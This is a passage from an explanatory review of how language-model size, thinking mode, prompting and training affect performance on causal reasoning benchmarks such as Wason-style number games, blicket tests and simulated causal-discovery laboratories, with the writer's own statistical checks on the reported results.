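The table shows the results for the three Qwen3 models. The ratio is the number of tests that contradicted the model's guess divided by the number that agreed with it.

| Parameters | Thinking | Games solved (of 80) | Solved on first guess | Solved after testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | off | 5 (6%) | 1 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 14 billion | off | 18 (23%) | 14 | 4 | 0.72 |
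| 32 billion | off | 26 (33%) | 18 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 8 billion | on | 17 (21%) | 7 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 14 billion | on | 27 (34%) | 10 | 17 | 0.19 |
| 32 billion | on | 33 (41%) | 12 | 21 | 0.14 |

With thinking on, the largest model solved almost twice as many games as the smallest, but the ratio stayed near 0.15, meaning that only about one test in eight contradicted the model's guess. So a larger model can succeed more often without being less biased. Turning thinking on also raised success at every size, but it lowered the ratio.

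With thinking off, most of the gain from size came from better first guesses, made before the model had tested anything. The model sees the same opening prompt in all four games that share a starting triple, so on average its first guess can be right in at most a quarter of the games, or 20 of the 80. The largest model's first guess was right in 18, so it must have named one of the four intended rules almost every time, whereas the smallest hardly ever did. When the first guess was wrong, the smallest model went on to solve only 4 of 79 games by testing, and the largest 8 of 62. GPT-4o solved nine games, all on the first guess, and its 45 rounds of tests led to no further solutions.

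With thinking on, the models learned from their tests, and the larger ones learned more. Of the games where its first guess was wrong, the smallest model went on to solve 14%, the middle one 24% and the largest 31%.

One weakness of the ratio is that it mostly reflects unsolved games, because Jhaveri and colleagues count all 45 tests from an unsolved game but only the tests before the right guess in a solved one. For the largest model with thinking on, about 2,100 tests came from unsolved games and about 360 from solved ones. In solved games, the ratio rose with model size, from 0.10 to 0.13 to 0.24. Larger models may therefore have been slightly more critical of their guesses in the games they solved, but there was no such trend in unsolved games.

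Across model families, a higher ratio did correlate with more success. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ratio of the thinking models (0.66) and solved 73% of its games, more than any other model. Contradictory tests seem useful, but they aren't the main thing Qwen3 gained from extra parameters.

In another experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave the thinking models a list of twelve candidate rules, told them that the rules were equally likely, and allowed only four tests and five guesses. The ratios were much higher, at 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, and rose with size. The models succeeded 69%, 79% and 77% of the time, so the largest no longer had an advantage over the middle one. Guessing five different rules without testing would have succeeded 42% of the time, which leaves less room for differences than in the main game.

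The higher ratios suggest that the models often ran confirming tests because they hadn't come up with another rule. This fits with the finding that GPT-4o explored blicket machines better when GX-Chen and colleagues made it work from an explicit list of hypotheses.

### The same models on blickets

Jhaveri and colleagues also gave the models blicket tests with the same 45 rounds of guessing and testing. In each round, a model could place any set of objects on the machine. Each game had four or eight objects, two or three of which were blickets, and an OR, AND or XOR rule. Under the XOR rule, the machine lights up only if exactly one blicket is on it. Each of the 12 combinations of these settings appeared in 16 games, for a total of 192. To solve a game, a model had to name both the right blickets and the right rule.

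| Parameters | Solved, thinking off | Solved, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 11% | 32% |
| 14 billion | 25% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 64% | 57% |

The largest model did better with thinking off, but the difference could easily be chance. If we treat the games as independent, the standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n games, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

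With 0.64 and 0.57 on 192 games each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.64 × 0.36/192 + 0.57 × 0.43/192), or about 0.050. The difference of 0.07 is about 1.4 standard errors. If thinking made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 16% of the time. Because the two modes played the same set of games, comparing them game by game could be more precise, but this can't be done from the published totals.

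The same calculation gives much clearer results elsewhere. Thinking raised the success of the two smaller models by about five standard errors each. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters, the cleaner comparison of size, raised success by about 3.6 standard errors whether thinking was on or off. On number rules, the same step raised it by 3.0 standard errors with thinking off and 1.8 with it on, though those 80 games reused only 20 starting triples and so weren't really independent. The gains from this step are good evidence that size helps. The jump from 25% to 64% with thinking off is more impressive, but Alibaba's training method also changes at that point, so size may not explain all of it.

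Jhaveri and colleagues report only totals over all 12 combinations, not separate results for each rule or number of objects, so we can't tell directly whether larger Qwen3 models have a smaller gap between OR and AND. Only a third of the games had an OR rule, so a model that always proposed OR could solve at most 33%. The smallest model scored below that in both modes. The largest scored 64% overall with thinking off, so it must have solved at least 46% of the AND and XOR games. It may still prefer OR, but it also proposes other rules.

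The ratio is harder to interpret here than with number rules. A test agrees with a guess if the guess predicts that the machine will light up. With two blickets, an OR guess predicts light for three quarters of all combinations, and an AND guess for one quarter. A model that tested random combinations would have a ratio of about 0.33 when its guess was OR and 3 when its guess was AND. With thinking off, the ratio rose from 0.36 for the smallest model to 1.00 for the largest. The largest model may have had less confirmation bias, or it may have guessed AND rules more often.

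### Thinking in opposites

Psychologists have found ways to make people better at Wason's task, and Jhaveri and colleagues tried two of them on the models. In "think in opposites", the prompt tells the model to pick one feature of the previous triple and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. For example, 97, 67, 37 is decreasing, so the model might try 37, 67, 97. If the new triple also fits, the order probably doesn't matter. The prompt also tells the model to test triples that contradict its current idea as well as ones that confirm it.

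With thinking on, this raised success on number rules from 42% to 55%, averaged over six models. The ratio also rose, from 0.14 to 0.54 for the largest Qwen3 model. This is better evidence that contradictory tests help than a correlation between models, because each model's parameters stay the same. But the models also wrote more (about 40% more per turn for the largest Qwen3), so some of the improvement could come from the extra thinking.

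With thinking off, the prompt added only about 6 percentage points on number rules and made no difference on blickets. A model that writes only a few tokens per turn has little chance to list features and reverse them.

The second method, "dual goal", has models look for two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. It raised the thinking models' success rate by 15 points but lowered the other models' by 6. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 with thinking off fell from 33% to 10%.

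Jhaveri and colleagues then tried to make the improvement permanent through training. A "teacher" model played 1,600 games with the opposites prompt, using a separate set of rules, which produced 72,000 examples of reasoning followed by a test. A "student" model learned to produce the same reasoning and tests from the ordinary prompt alone. The table shows results for students that learned from their own outputs, all with thinking on. None of these students had 14 billion parameters.

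| Parameters | Number rules: ordinary | Opposites prompt | After training | Blickets: ordinary | Opposites prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 21% | 36% | 35% | 32% | 40% | 34% |
| 14 billion | 34% | 48% | – | 50% | 61% | – |
| 32 billion | 41% | 61% | 64% | 57% | 86% | 77% |

On number rules, the opposites prompt helped almost as much as quadrupling the model's size. The smallest model solved 36% with the prompt, while the largest solved 41% without it. After training on the largest model's outputs with the opposites prompt, the smallest model solved 59%, well above the largest model's score with the ordinary prompt.

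Very little of that carried over to blickets. The same student improved only from 32% to 38%, which isn't clearly different from no improvement. The largest model, trained on its own outputs, improved from 57% to 77%, far more than chance would explain. Training on number rules therefore made up for a difference in size within that game, but only the larger model clearly improved at a new one.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tested whether the trained models were better at correcting wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, and only the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, improved. This conflicts with the earlier result, which might suggest that larger models learn more general lessons from the same training. With two sizes and two new tasks, it's too early to say that transfer depends on size.

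The largest model solved 57% of blicket games with thinking on, but 86% with short advice that contained no information about the rules or the objects. Much of its difficulty without the advice therefore came from how it chose its tests.

### Accepting and rejecting explanations

Causal reasoning also includes judging explanations, and size may matter differently there than in experiments. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) contains about 3,000 questions from school textbooks and exams, each with an assertion and a reason. In one question, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement and posture, and the reason is that the medulla oblongata controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both are true statements about the brain, but the second doesn't explain the first.

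Liu and colleagues asked 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters whether each reason explained its assertion. The most informative questions are the 1,895 in which both statements are true. The reason is a correct explanation in 62% of these, so a model that always answers yes would score 62%. To correct for this, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for a model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart:

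(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TP + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct yes and no answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones.

| Model | Real explanations accepted | False explanations rejected | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 12% | 87% | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 70% | 68% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 85% | 64% | 0.50 |
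| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 27% | 73% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 71% | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 80% | 74% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 87% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 78% | 76% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 85% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 90% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 93% | 36% | 0.37 |

In the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, the smallest models rejected most explanations and the largest accepted most of them. Accepting more explanations raises a model's score on the real ones, even if the model is no better at telling them from false ones. The smallest models couldn't tell them apart at all, and this ability did improve with size up to roughly 14 billion parameters. Beyond that, the larger Qwen models accepted more explanations but were no better at distinguishing real from false. Gemma 3 doesn't follow the pattern, because even its 4-billion-parameter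 version accepted nearly everything.

Liu and colleagues think the models mistake similarity of meaning for explanation. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, they found that the similarity between an assertion and its reason averaged 0.571 for false explanations the model accepted and 0.547 for those it rejected. The difference is consistent across the models they examined, but it is only about a third of the standard deviation within each group, so similarity can account for only some of the mistakes.

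No model scored above 0.55, and models from three families reached exactly that score. Liu and colleagues interpret this plateau as a limit on what scaling can achieve. The questions may also be partly responsible, since textbook writers may disagree about what counts as "the correct explanation" of a fact. About a quarter of the questions are about mathematics, where one statement can justify another but doesn't cause it. Including these non-causal questions doesn't fully explain the plateau, because the largest models of four families averaged 0.53 on mathematics and only 0.32 on biology.

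### Stated causes and imagined changes

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *METER* that the effect of size depends on the kind of causal question. They wrote three multiple-choice questions about each of 4,145 short passages. In their example, a blocked artery is reducing blood flow to a patient's heart muscle. The first question asks what caused the poor blood supply, and the passage states the answer. The second asks what would happen if doctors performed a procedure to open the artery. The third asks whether the patient would have suffered less damage if doctors had found the blockage earlier.

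To make recall less useful, the researchers kept only cause-and-effect pairs that several leading models did not identify as linked without the passage. The table shows accuracy when the prompt gave no worked examples and did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Stated cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 86.3% | 64.5% | 51.4% |
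| Qwen3, 14 billion | 88.0% | 67.5% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The 4-billion-parameter model was as good as the 32-billion-parameter one at finding a stated cause, but accuracy on intervention and counterfactual questions kept rising with size. The smallest Qwen3, with 0.6 billion parameters, got about 22% of the intervention questions and 19% of the counterfactual ones right, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options. With more than 4,000 questions of each kind, a difference of four percentage points is about four standard errors, so this trend is much more certain than those in the number game.

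On questions about stated causes, Qwen3 models stopped improving with more parameters. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6 points above that plateau, so higher scores are possible.

The model's errors also varied by type of question. Li and colleagues designed each wrong option to represent a particular mistake. On questions about causes stated in the passage, 55% of the 4-billion-parameter model's errors were irrelevant facts from the passage. On interventions, its most common error, at 39%, was an outcome the passage didn't support. On counterfactuals, 37% of its errors were unsupported outcomes and 34% contradicted the passage or the question. So the model could usually find a cause in the text but often failed to work out what would follow from changing it.

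These questions still test reading comprehension, because the passage states the causal relationship. The results show that larger models are better at working out the consequences of a stated cause, which would help them interpret an experiment but not necessarily choose one.

### Very small models

*BabyReasoningBench* (Dhole, 2026) tested two GPT-2 models on 19 tasks from child psychology, including a simplified blicket test. One model was trained on 10 million words of text, including speech directed at children, and the other on 100 million. These figures measure training text rather than parameters, so the study concerns a different kind of scale.

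The two models averaged almost the same score across all the tasks, 52% and 54%. On the blicket questions, the model with more training text got 8 right and the other got 7, but there were only 11 questions, and they didn't test the difference between AND and OR. On another task, about inferring causal structure, the model with more text got 2 of 11 right and the other got 9.

Swings that large can result from how the questions were written. GPT-5.2 wrote one question for each task and then ten variants of it, so a model that tends to pick an answer because of its wording can get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. Dhole concludes that the benefits of scale were selective and inconsistent, but the results on the causal tasks are too noisy to support even that conclusion.

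### Separating size from thinking and training

Models of the same size but with different training sometimes differ as much as any models in the Qwen3 family. QwQ has 32 billion parameters, like the largest Qwen3 model that Jhaveri and colleagues tested. With the ordinary prompt, QwQ solved 50% of the number games and 80% of the blicket games, compared with 41% and 57% for that Qwen3 model with thinking on. QwQ also wrote about 70% more per turn in the number games, so its advantage could come from its training, from longer thinking or from both.

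More thinking doesn't always help, however. Llama 3.3 and the Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 both have 70 billion parameters, but only the DeepSeek version writes out long reasoning. It did better than Llama 3.3 on number rules (35% against 21%) but much worse on blickets (41% against 78%). The drop on blickets is about eight standard errors, far more than chance would explain. GX-Chen and colleagues similarly found that o3-mini and o4-mini explored AND machines more slowly at higher reasoning-effort settings.

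Thinking seems to make models better at working out which rule fits the evidence, but it can also make them more likely to choose confirming tests. This explanation fits most of the results above. The ratio fell with thinking on for all three Qwen3 models in the number games, and it was lower for the DeepSeek version of Llama than for the original in both games. If a task depends mainly on interpreting results, thinking helps more than it hurts. When the opposites prompt corrected the choice of tests, the largest Qwen3 model with thinking on solved 86% of its blicket games, more than any other model Jhaveri and colleagues tested on those games.

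Size seems to help in a different way. Larger models come up with more of the plausible rules before testing anything, and they are better at working out the consequences of a cause. Both abilities are useful in almost any causal task, which probably explains why success so often rises with size. But among the thinking models in the number game, size had little effect on how often a model tried to disprove its own guess. A few sentences of advice, or training on another model's examples, changed this considerably.

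## Why accuracy falls as the number of possible causes grows

Larger models do better on causal tasks of a fixed size, but accuracy usually falls as the task itself grows, as it did when GX-Chen and colleagues went from four objects to eight. There are at least four possible reasons:

- More candidate causes mean more hypotheses, so a player needs more evidence to find the right one.
- If a trial counts as correct only when every object is right, a model can fail more trials without getting any worse at judging single objects.
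- A larger problem takes more steps, and one early mistake can spoil the rest.
- The model may choose uninformative experiments or stop too soon, which matters more when there is more to find out.

All four would make accuracy fall as problems grow, so we can't tell from the fall alone which is responsible. More informative evidence comes from comparing models with an ideal player, counting mistakes on single objects or arrows, and giving models experiments that someone else has chosen well.

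### Counting hypotheses and tests

In a blicket test, each extra object doubles the number of hypotheses but adds only one test to the minimum. A series of n yes-or-no tests has 2^n possible sequences of results. Each hypothesis must lead to a different sequence to be told apart from the others, so n must be at least log₂ of the number of hypotheses. N objects are usually counted as giving 2^(N+1) hypotheses, so the minimum is N + 1 tests, which is 5 for four objects and 9 for eight. Leaving out duplicate hypotheses doesn't change either minimum.

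Going from four objects to eight multiplies the number of hypotheses by 16 but slightly less than doubles the number of tests. The oracle solved every game at both sizes within 32 moves, so the extra hypotheses made the game longer, but it was still possible to collect enough evidence.

The number of hypotheses grows much faster if any variable may affect any other, as long as the arrows in the causal graph don't form a loop.

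| Variables | Possible causal graphs | Minimum yes-or-no tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 543 | 10 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 15 |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | 22 |
| 7 | 1,138,779,265 | 31 |

These counts come from a standard formula, where a(n) is the number of graphs with n variables and a(0) = 1:

a(n) = Σ (−1)^(k+1) × C(n, k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × a(n−k), summed over k from 1 to n

Every graph without loops has at least one variable that no arrow points to. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k such variables. Each of them may or may not have an arrow to each of the other n − k variables, which gives 2^(k(n−k)) possibilities, and those other variables form a smaller graph without loops. The terms in the sum over k alternate in sign to correct for counting some graphs more than once. For three variables, the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

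The minimums in the table apply only to yes-or-no tests. An experiment that measures every variable can rule out far more than half of the graphs at once, so a few experiments may still be enough to find the right graph among a billion.

Hypotheses may also become harder to tell apart as their number grows. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) studies questions like those in Corr2Cause. The list of correlations in each question grows with the square of the number of variables, but the lists for two similar graphs may differ in only a few entries. With 24 variables, the two texts can be more than 99% identical.

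Their theorem covers models that score an answer by multiplying its features by a set of weights. If the total size of the weights is at most B and the size of the features at most κ, the scores of two answers can differ by at most

B × κ × √(2δ)

where δ measures how dissimilar the two answers' features are. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d², so doubling the number of variables roughly halves the largest possible difference. They conclude that fine-tuning and worked examples in the prompt can't overcome the problem, whatever the size of the model.

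That conclusion is too strong, because the theorem applies to fine-tuning only if training barely changes the model's features. It also doesn't describe a model that works through an algorithm in writing, which can compare two long lists entry by entry, however similar they are. The benchmark that accompanies the theorem has 18,000 test questions with 7 to 24 variables, but the correct answer to every one is "no", so a program that rejects every claim would get a perfect score.

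### Scoring every object at once

Suppose a model judges each object correctly with probability 0.95, and its mistakes are independent. Its all-correct accuracy is 0.95⁴ = 0.81 with four objects and 0.95⁸ = 0.66 with eight. All-correct accuracy falls by 15 percentage points even though the model's accuracy on each object stays the same.

If a model judges each object as accurately with eight objects as with four, and its mistakes are independent, the share of trials in which it judges every object correctly should be the square of the share with four. A model that scores 81% with four objects should then score about 66% with eight. If it scores 50% instead, it has become worse at judging single objects, or its mistakes have become more spread out across trials.

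Mistakes often occur together, though. A player who wrongly assumes an OR rule may misjudge several objects for the same reason. If all the mistakes fell in the same trials, all-correct accuracy would be 95% at either size. In this example, scoring could therefore explain anywhere from none to all of the 15-point fall. The published all-correct figures don't show where a real model lies in that range, but accuracy on single objects would.

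### Mistakes over many steps

The same arithmetic applies to a chain of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 95% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. A small improvement in a model that is already accurate can therefore let it finish a much longer task.

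Others had attributed models' failures on long puzzles to poor reasoning. Sinha and colleagues tested whether models also fail when they only have to carry out a plan. Their task requires no planning or background knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that matches five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model reads a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

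With thinking turned off, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, so size helped even though the smaller ones could already do each step.

Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, although the formula assumes that p stays constant. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more mistakes when their own history contained more of them. Very large models were almost perfect after a history without mistakes, but still got worse after one with many. Qwen3 models with thinking on didn't have this problem.

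Thinking also let models take many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each of GPT-5's steps was equally reliable, it got about 99.99% of them right.

A model in a causal experiment also reads its own earlier moves and conclusions, so an early misreading could cause later ones. But the steps vary more than additions do. Deciding whether a machine that stays dark rules out a hypothesis is harder than adding 37 to a total, and a later experiment can reveal an earlier mistake.

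### Hidden systems of three to seven variables

*CausaLab* measures in the most detail how performance changes with the size of a causal system. Each of its simulated laboratories has a hidden structural causal model that links a crystal's properties, such as temperature and conductivity, to its resonance frequency. In the main experiments, each variable equals a base value plus a weighted sum of its direct causes. The language model reads two earlier measurement records and then experiments on one crystal, adjusting one property at a time and reading the new values of all the variables. It then predicts the frequency of a second crystal that follows the same equations but has different property values.

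An adjustment changes a property's base value, but the property still responds to its causes. With k variables, the model can make up to 4(k − 1) adjustments. At each step, it writes down its current causal graph and its equation for the frequency, and the researchers compare both with the true ones.

The table shows results for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort and for GPT-5-mini, on 50 systems of each size. The number of wrong arrows is the structural Hamming distance, which counts missing, extra and reversed arrows.

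| Variables | Adjustments allowed | True arrows | GPT-5.2: correct predictions | GPT-5.2: wrong arrows | GPT-5-mini: correct predictions | GPT-5-mini: wrong arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2.6 | 100% | 0.0 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.5 | 94% | 0.4 | 48% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 16 | 7.3 | 92% | 1.3 | 18% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 8.8 | 80% | 2.7 | 24% | 5.5 |
| 7 | 24 | 10.3 | 64% | 4.8 | 16% | 7.5 |

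With seven variables, Qwen3.5 got 36% of its predictions right with thinking on and 22% with it off. With thinking off, it averaged 10.8 wrong arrows, so a graph with no arrows would have scored slightly better.

*Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026) argues that as graphs become more complex, performance often drops sharply at a capacity limit instead of declining smoothly. GPT-5-mini's predictions fit this pattern fairly well, with a steep drop between three and five variables. GPT-5.2's performance declines gradually until six variables and only somewhat more steeply after that.

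GPT-5.2 got worse at judging individual relationships as the graphs grew, so scoring can't explain the rise in wrong arrows. A larger graph offers more opportunities for mistakes, but GPT-5.2's mistakes per pair of variables also rose, from 0.07 at four variables to 0.23 at seven. The larger graphs were also sparser, with arrows between 49% of pairs at seven variables compared with 76% at four, which should have made each pair easier for a model that tends to leave arrows out.

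The number of hypotheses doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because a few adjustments provide enough information to identify the whole system. Suppose raising temperature by 10 raises conductivity by 20 and frequency by 70, while raising conductivity by 10 raises frequency by 30 and doesn't change temperature. Each unit of conductivity then adds 3 to frequency, so the rise of 20 in conductivity accounts for 60 of the 70. Temperature must add the other 10 directly. Two adjustments are therefore enough to work out all three causal links and their strengths.

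The same method works for larger linear systems if the model can adjust every property other than frequency, there are no hidden disturbances, and frequency doesn't affect anything else. It takes one adjustment for each of those other properties, so a seven-variable system needs six of the 24 allowed. The number of possible graphs grows from 25 to more than a billion, but the number of adjustments needed grows only from two to six.

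The amount of calculation does grow quickly. Three variables leave only one indirect route to subtract, but seven can leave many, and a mistake in one weight affects the others. The laboratory is a simple video game, so the models had to do these calculations in their written reasoning. The prompt also told them to carry their previous hypothesis forward and change only what new evidence had affected, which could preserve an early mistake. Still, simple slips like those Sinha and colleagues measured probably aren't enough to explain the fall in accuracy. Seven values after each of 24 adjustments make 168 numbers, and a model with 99.99% accuracy per step would get them all right 98% of the time.

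Changing the equations can lower accuracy as much as adding variables. Adding squared terms to the equations, while keeping the same four-variable graphs, cut GPT-5-mini's correct predictions from 48% to 24%, the same as its score with six variables and linear equations. The graphs it produced were only slightly worse, so it lost accuracy mainly because it couldn't work out the new frequency equation.

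### Correct predictions with incomplete graphs

A model can predict the frequency without finding the whole graph. In one variation with six variables, GPT-5.2 read 20 past records and couldn't make any adjustments. It predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of systems, but its graphs had an average F1 score of only 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1. With five records and up to 20 adjustments, it predicted correctly less often (80%), but its average F1 score was much higher (0.80). *CausaLab* describes this as a gap between predictive success and causal understanding.

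The low graph score can be misleading, however. GPT-5.2 drew only 32% of the true arrows from the 20 records, but every arrow it drew was correct. It found all the direct causes of the frequency, with the right weights, and this was enough for the prediction because the second crystal's other properties were visible.

The missing arrows would matter if someone asked how adjusting the temperature would change the frequency, because the model would then also need to know which other properties temperature affects. This may be why predicting well from passive records is weak evidence that a model could plan an intervention.

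### Unused experiments

The researchers attribute many of the failures to models committing to an answer too early. In four- and five-variable systems, GPT-5-mini left about half of its allowed adjustments unused, whether it succeeded or failed. With four variables, half is six adjustments, twice as many as the method above requires, so stopping there isn't necessarily a mistake.

There is better evidence that the model didn't check its work. In failed runs, its final equations usually didn't fit measurements it had already taken, whereas in successful runs they mostly did. When the researchers had GPT-5-mini compare its hypothesis with its data before answering, correct predictions on four-variable systems rose from 48% to 60%.

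That is a rise from 24 to 30 out of 50. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the difference is about 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 23% of the time. The idea is sensible, but a larger test is needed to tell whether the improvement is real.

Allowing GPT-5-mini more interventions helped little. With three records and four variables, it got 60% of predictions right with no interventions, 66% with 12 and 58% with 24. It improved much more in a variation where it received the results of a ready-made series of informative interventions instead of choosing its own.

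| GPT-5-mini | 4 variables | 6 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Own experiments: correct predictions | 48% | 24% |
| Ready-made experiments: correct predictions | 90% | 44% |
| Own experiments: graph score | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Ready-made experiments: graph score | 0.73 | 0.57 |

Poor experiments therefore caused much of GPT-5-mini's trouble at both system sizes. But they don't explain why the larger systems were harder, because accuracy also halved when the experiments were good. Drawing conclusions must be harder for this model with six variables than with four, whoever chooses the experiments. This resembles the earlier finding that some models misjudged blickets even with the oracle's records.

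The slightly lower graph scores are surprising, since the ready-made interventions should have helped with the graph too. The model may have used them mainly to fit the frequency equation and less to work out the other arrows.

### Up to eighteen variables

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on larger systems, but they have to find only the part of the graph that shows the direct causes of one outcome, and estimate how strong those causes are. Each sample uses part of a fixed budget, and an experiment uses more per sample than a passive observation. The variables have random names.

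Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not find the exact set of causes at any problem size from 6 to 18 variables. The average number of candidates it left unresolved rose from 4.6 to 8.5. Among the candidates it did resolve, it found a similar share of the true causes with 6 variables (48%) as with 18 (44%). Liu and colleagues conclude that adding variables mainly reduces how much of the problem the model investigates, rather than how well it judges what it investigates.

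The figures fit the second half of that conclusion better than the first. If every variable except the outcome counts as a candidate, the share left unresolved fell from at least three quarters to about half as the systems grew. The model still left a larger number of candidates unresolved in the bigger systems, and that number is what matters when the answer has to be exactly right. The comparison used only 70 systems and one model.

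Another experiment separated collecting evidence from interpreting it. Suppose X affects the outcome only through Z. Changing X then changes the outcome, even though X isn't a direct cause, unless the experimenter holds Z fixed. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 results from experiments that held the other variables fixed, and it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. When the experiments let the other variables change, it succeeded in 9 of the same 15. With so few systems, the gap could be due to chance, but 14 out of 15 is good evidence that the model can interpret a well-designed experiment.

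The model rarely designed experiments that held the other variables fixed on its own. With a budget 125 times larger, it found the exact causes in 78% of systems instead of 17%, but it still ran such an experiment in only 15% of its attempts. It spent most of the extra budget testing more candidates.

Across all the linear systems, Liu and colleagues attribute 94% of errors to experimental design. This figure leaves out passive observations, which can also reveal direct causes in these systems because there are no hidden variables. If the model gets credit for every answer that a correct analysis of its observations would have produced, the share attributed to design falls to 31%, and another 65% of errors are then cases where the model had enough data but didn't draw the right answer from it. The second calculation credits the model with analyses it never ran, but it shows that the 94% depends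 heavily on what counts as evidence.

A simple program that analysed the passive observations found the exact causes in all 300 trials at the default budget, so the observations contained enough information to solve the problem. In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra also found the exact causes in every system, without being told to hold other variables fixed. Three weaker models started to run experiments that held other variables fixed when they were given a five-step procedure, but their accuracy reached only 87%, 73% and 40%.

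*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) compares results on systems of five and seven variables, with the same amount of data and noise. From observations alone, GPT-5.4's score for finding arrows fell from 28% to 19%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed (35% and 34%). The PC algorithm, combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions, scored 50% with five variables and 49% with seven. With five variables but fewer and noisier measurements, it scored only 31%. Each kind of system had only eight examples, so small differences mean little, but poor data seems to hurt this algorithm more than two extra variables do.

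The algorithm averaged 43% across all difficulty levels, compared with 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% for GPT-5.4 when the models could intervene. Random graphs scored 24%. Both models scored slightly lower when they had access to statistical tools, partly because they ran more calculations and fewer interventions.

### Models that can run code

If calculation is the main obstacle, letting a model write programs should help. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without Python on hidden systems of 10 to 30 variables. The 70 tasks include listing all causes of a variable and choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group. The last column of the table is for a setup in which the model plans, analyses, interprets and designs experiments in separate stages.

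| Model | No code | Code | Code in separate stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 86% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 79% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 61% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 77% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 37% | 60% |

Writing code made little difference to the models that scored best without it, and it lowered the scores of some others. A model gets only four turns per task, so using one to write a program may leave it with one fewer experiment. The scores show that a current model can handle more than ten variables, but they combine systems of different sizes and don't show a trend. The questions make the tasks easier by specifying which relationship or decision matters. On a larger set of similar tasks, models that answered without any data scored between 38% and 58%.

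In a second set of tasks, the model doesn't get that help. The output of a production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has fallen. The model has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls will restore output, and it can write Python to analyse the results. To succeed, it must recover at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra did both in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%.

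Success at restoring the output varies widely with the hidden structure, even though the number of controls stays about the same. GPT-6 Astra found a working repair in 83% of cases where only one setting could reach the cause, 61% where two controls worked mainly together, and 6% where two independent causes each needed their own repair. Claude Opus 5.5, tested on a larger set of cases, scored 65%, 3% and 2% respectively.

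This suggests that the number of true causes, and how they combine, can matter more than the number of candidates. With perfectly reliable yes-or-no tests, finding one cause among 25 takes at least 5 tests, and finding a pair takes at least 9, because there are 300 possible pairs. Both fit within 15 experiments. The tests in this task are less clear-cut, because the model must also find the right dose and some controls do harm. According to Chen and colleagues, the strongest models usually tested the right controls but often missed the dose or combination that worked. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3% on pairs that work together, which resembles the trouble earlier models had with AND machines. A preference for single causes is only one possible explanation.

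### Causal graphs in published papers

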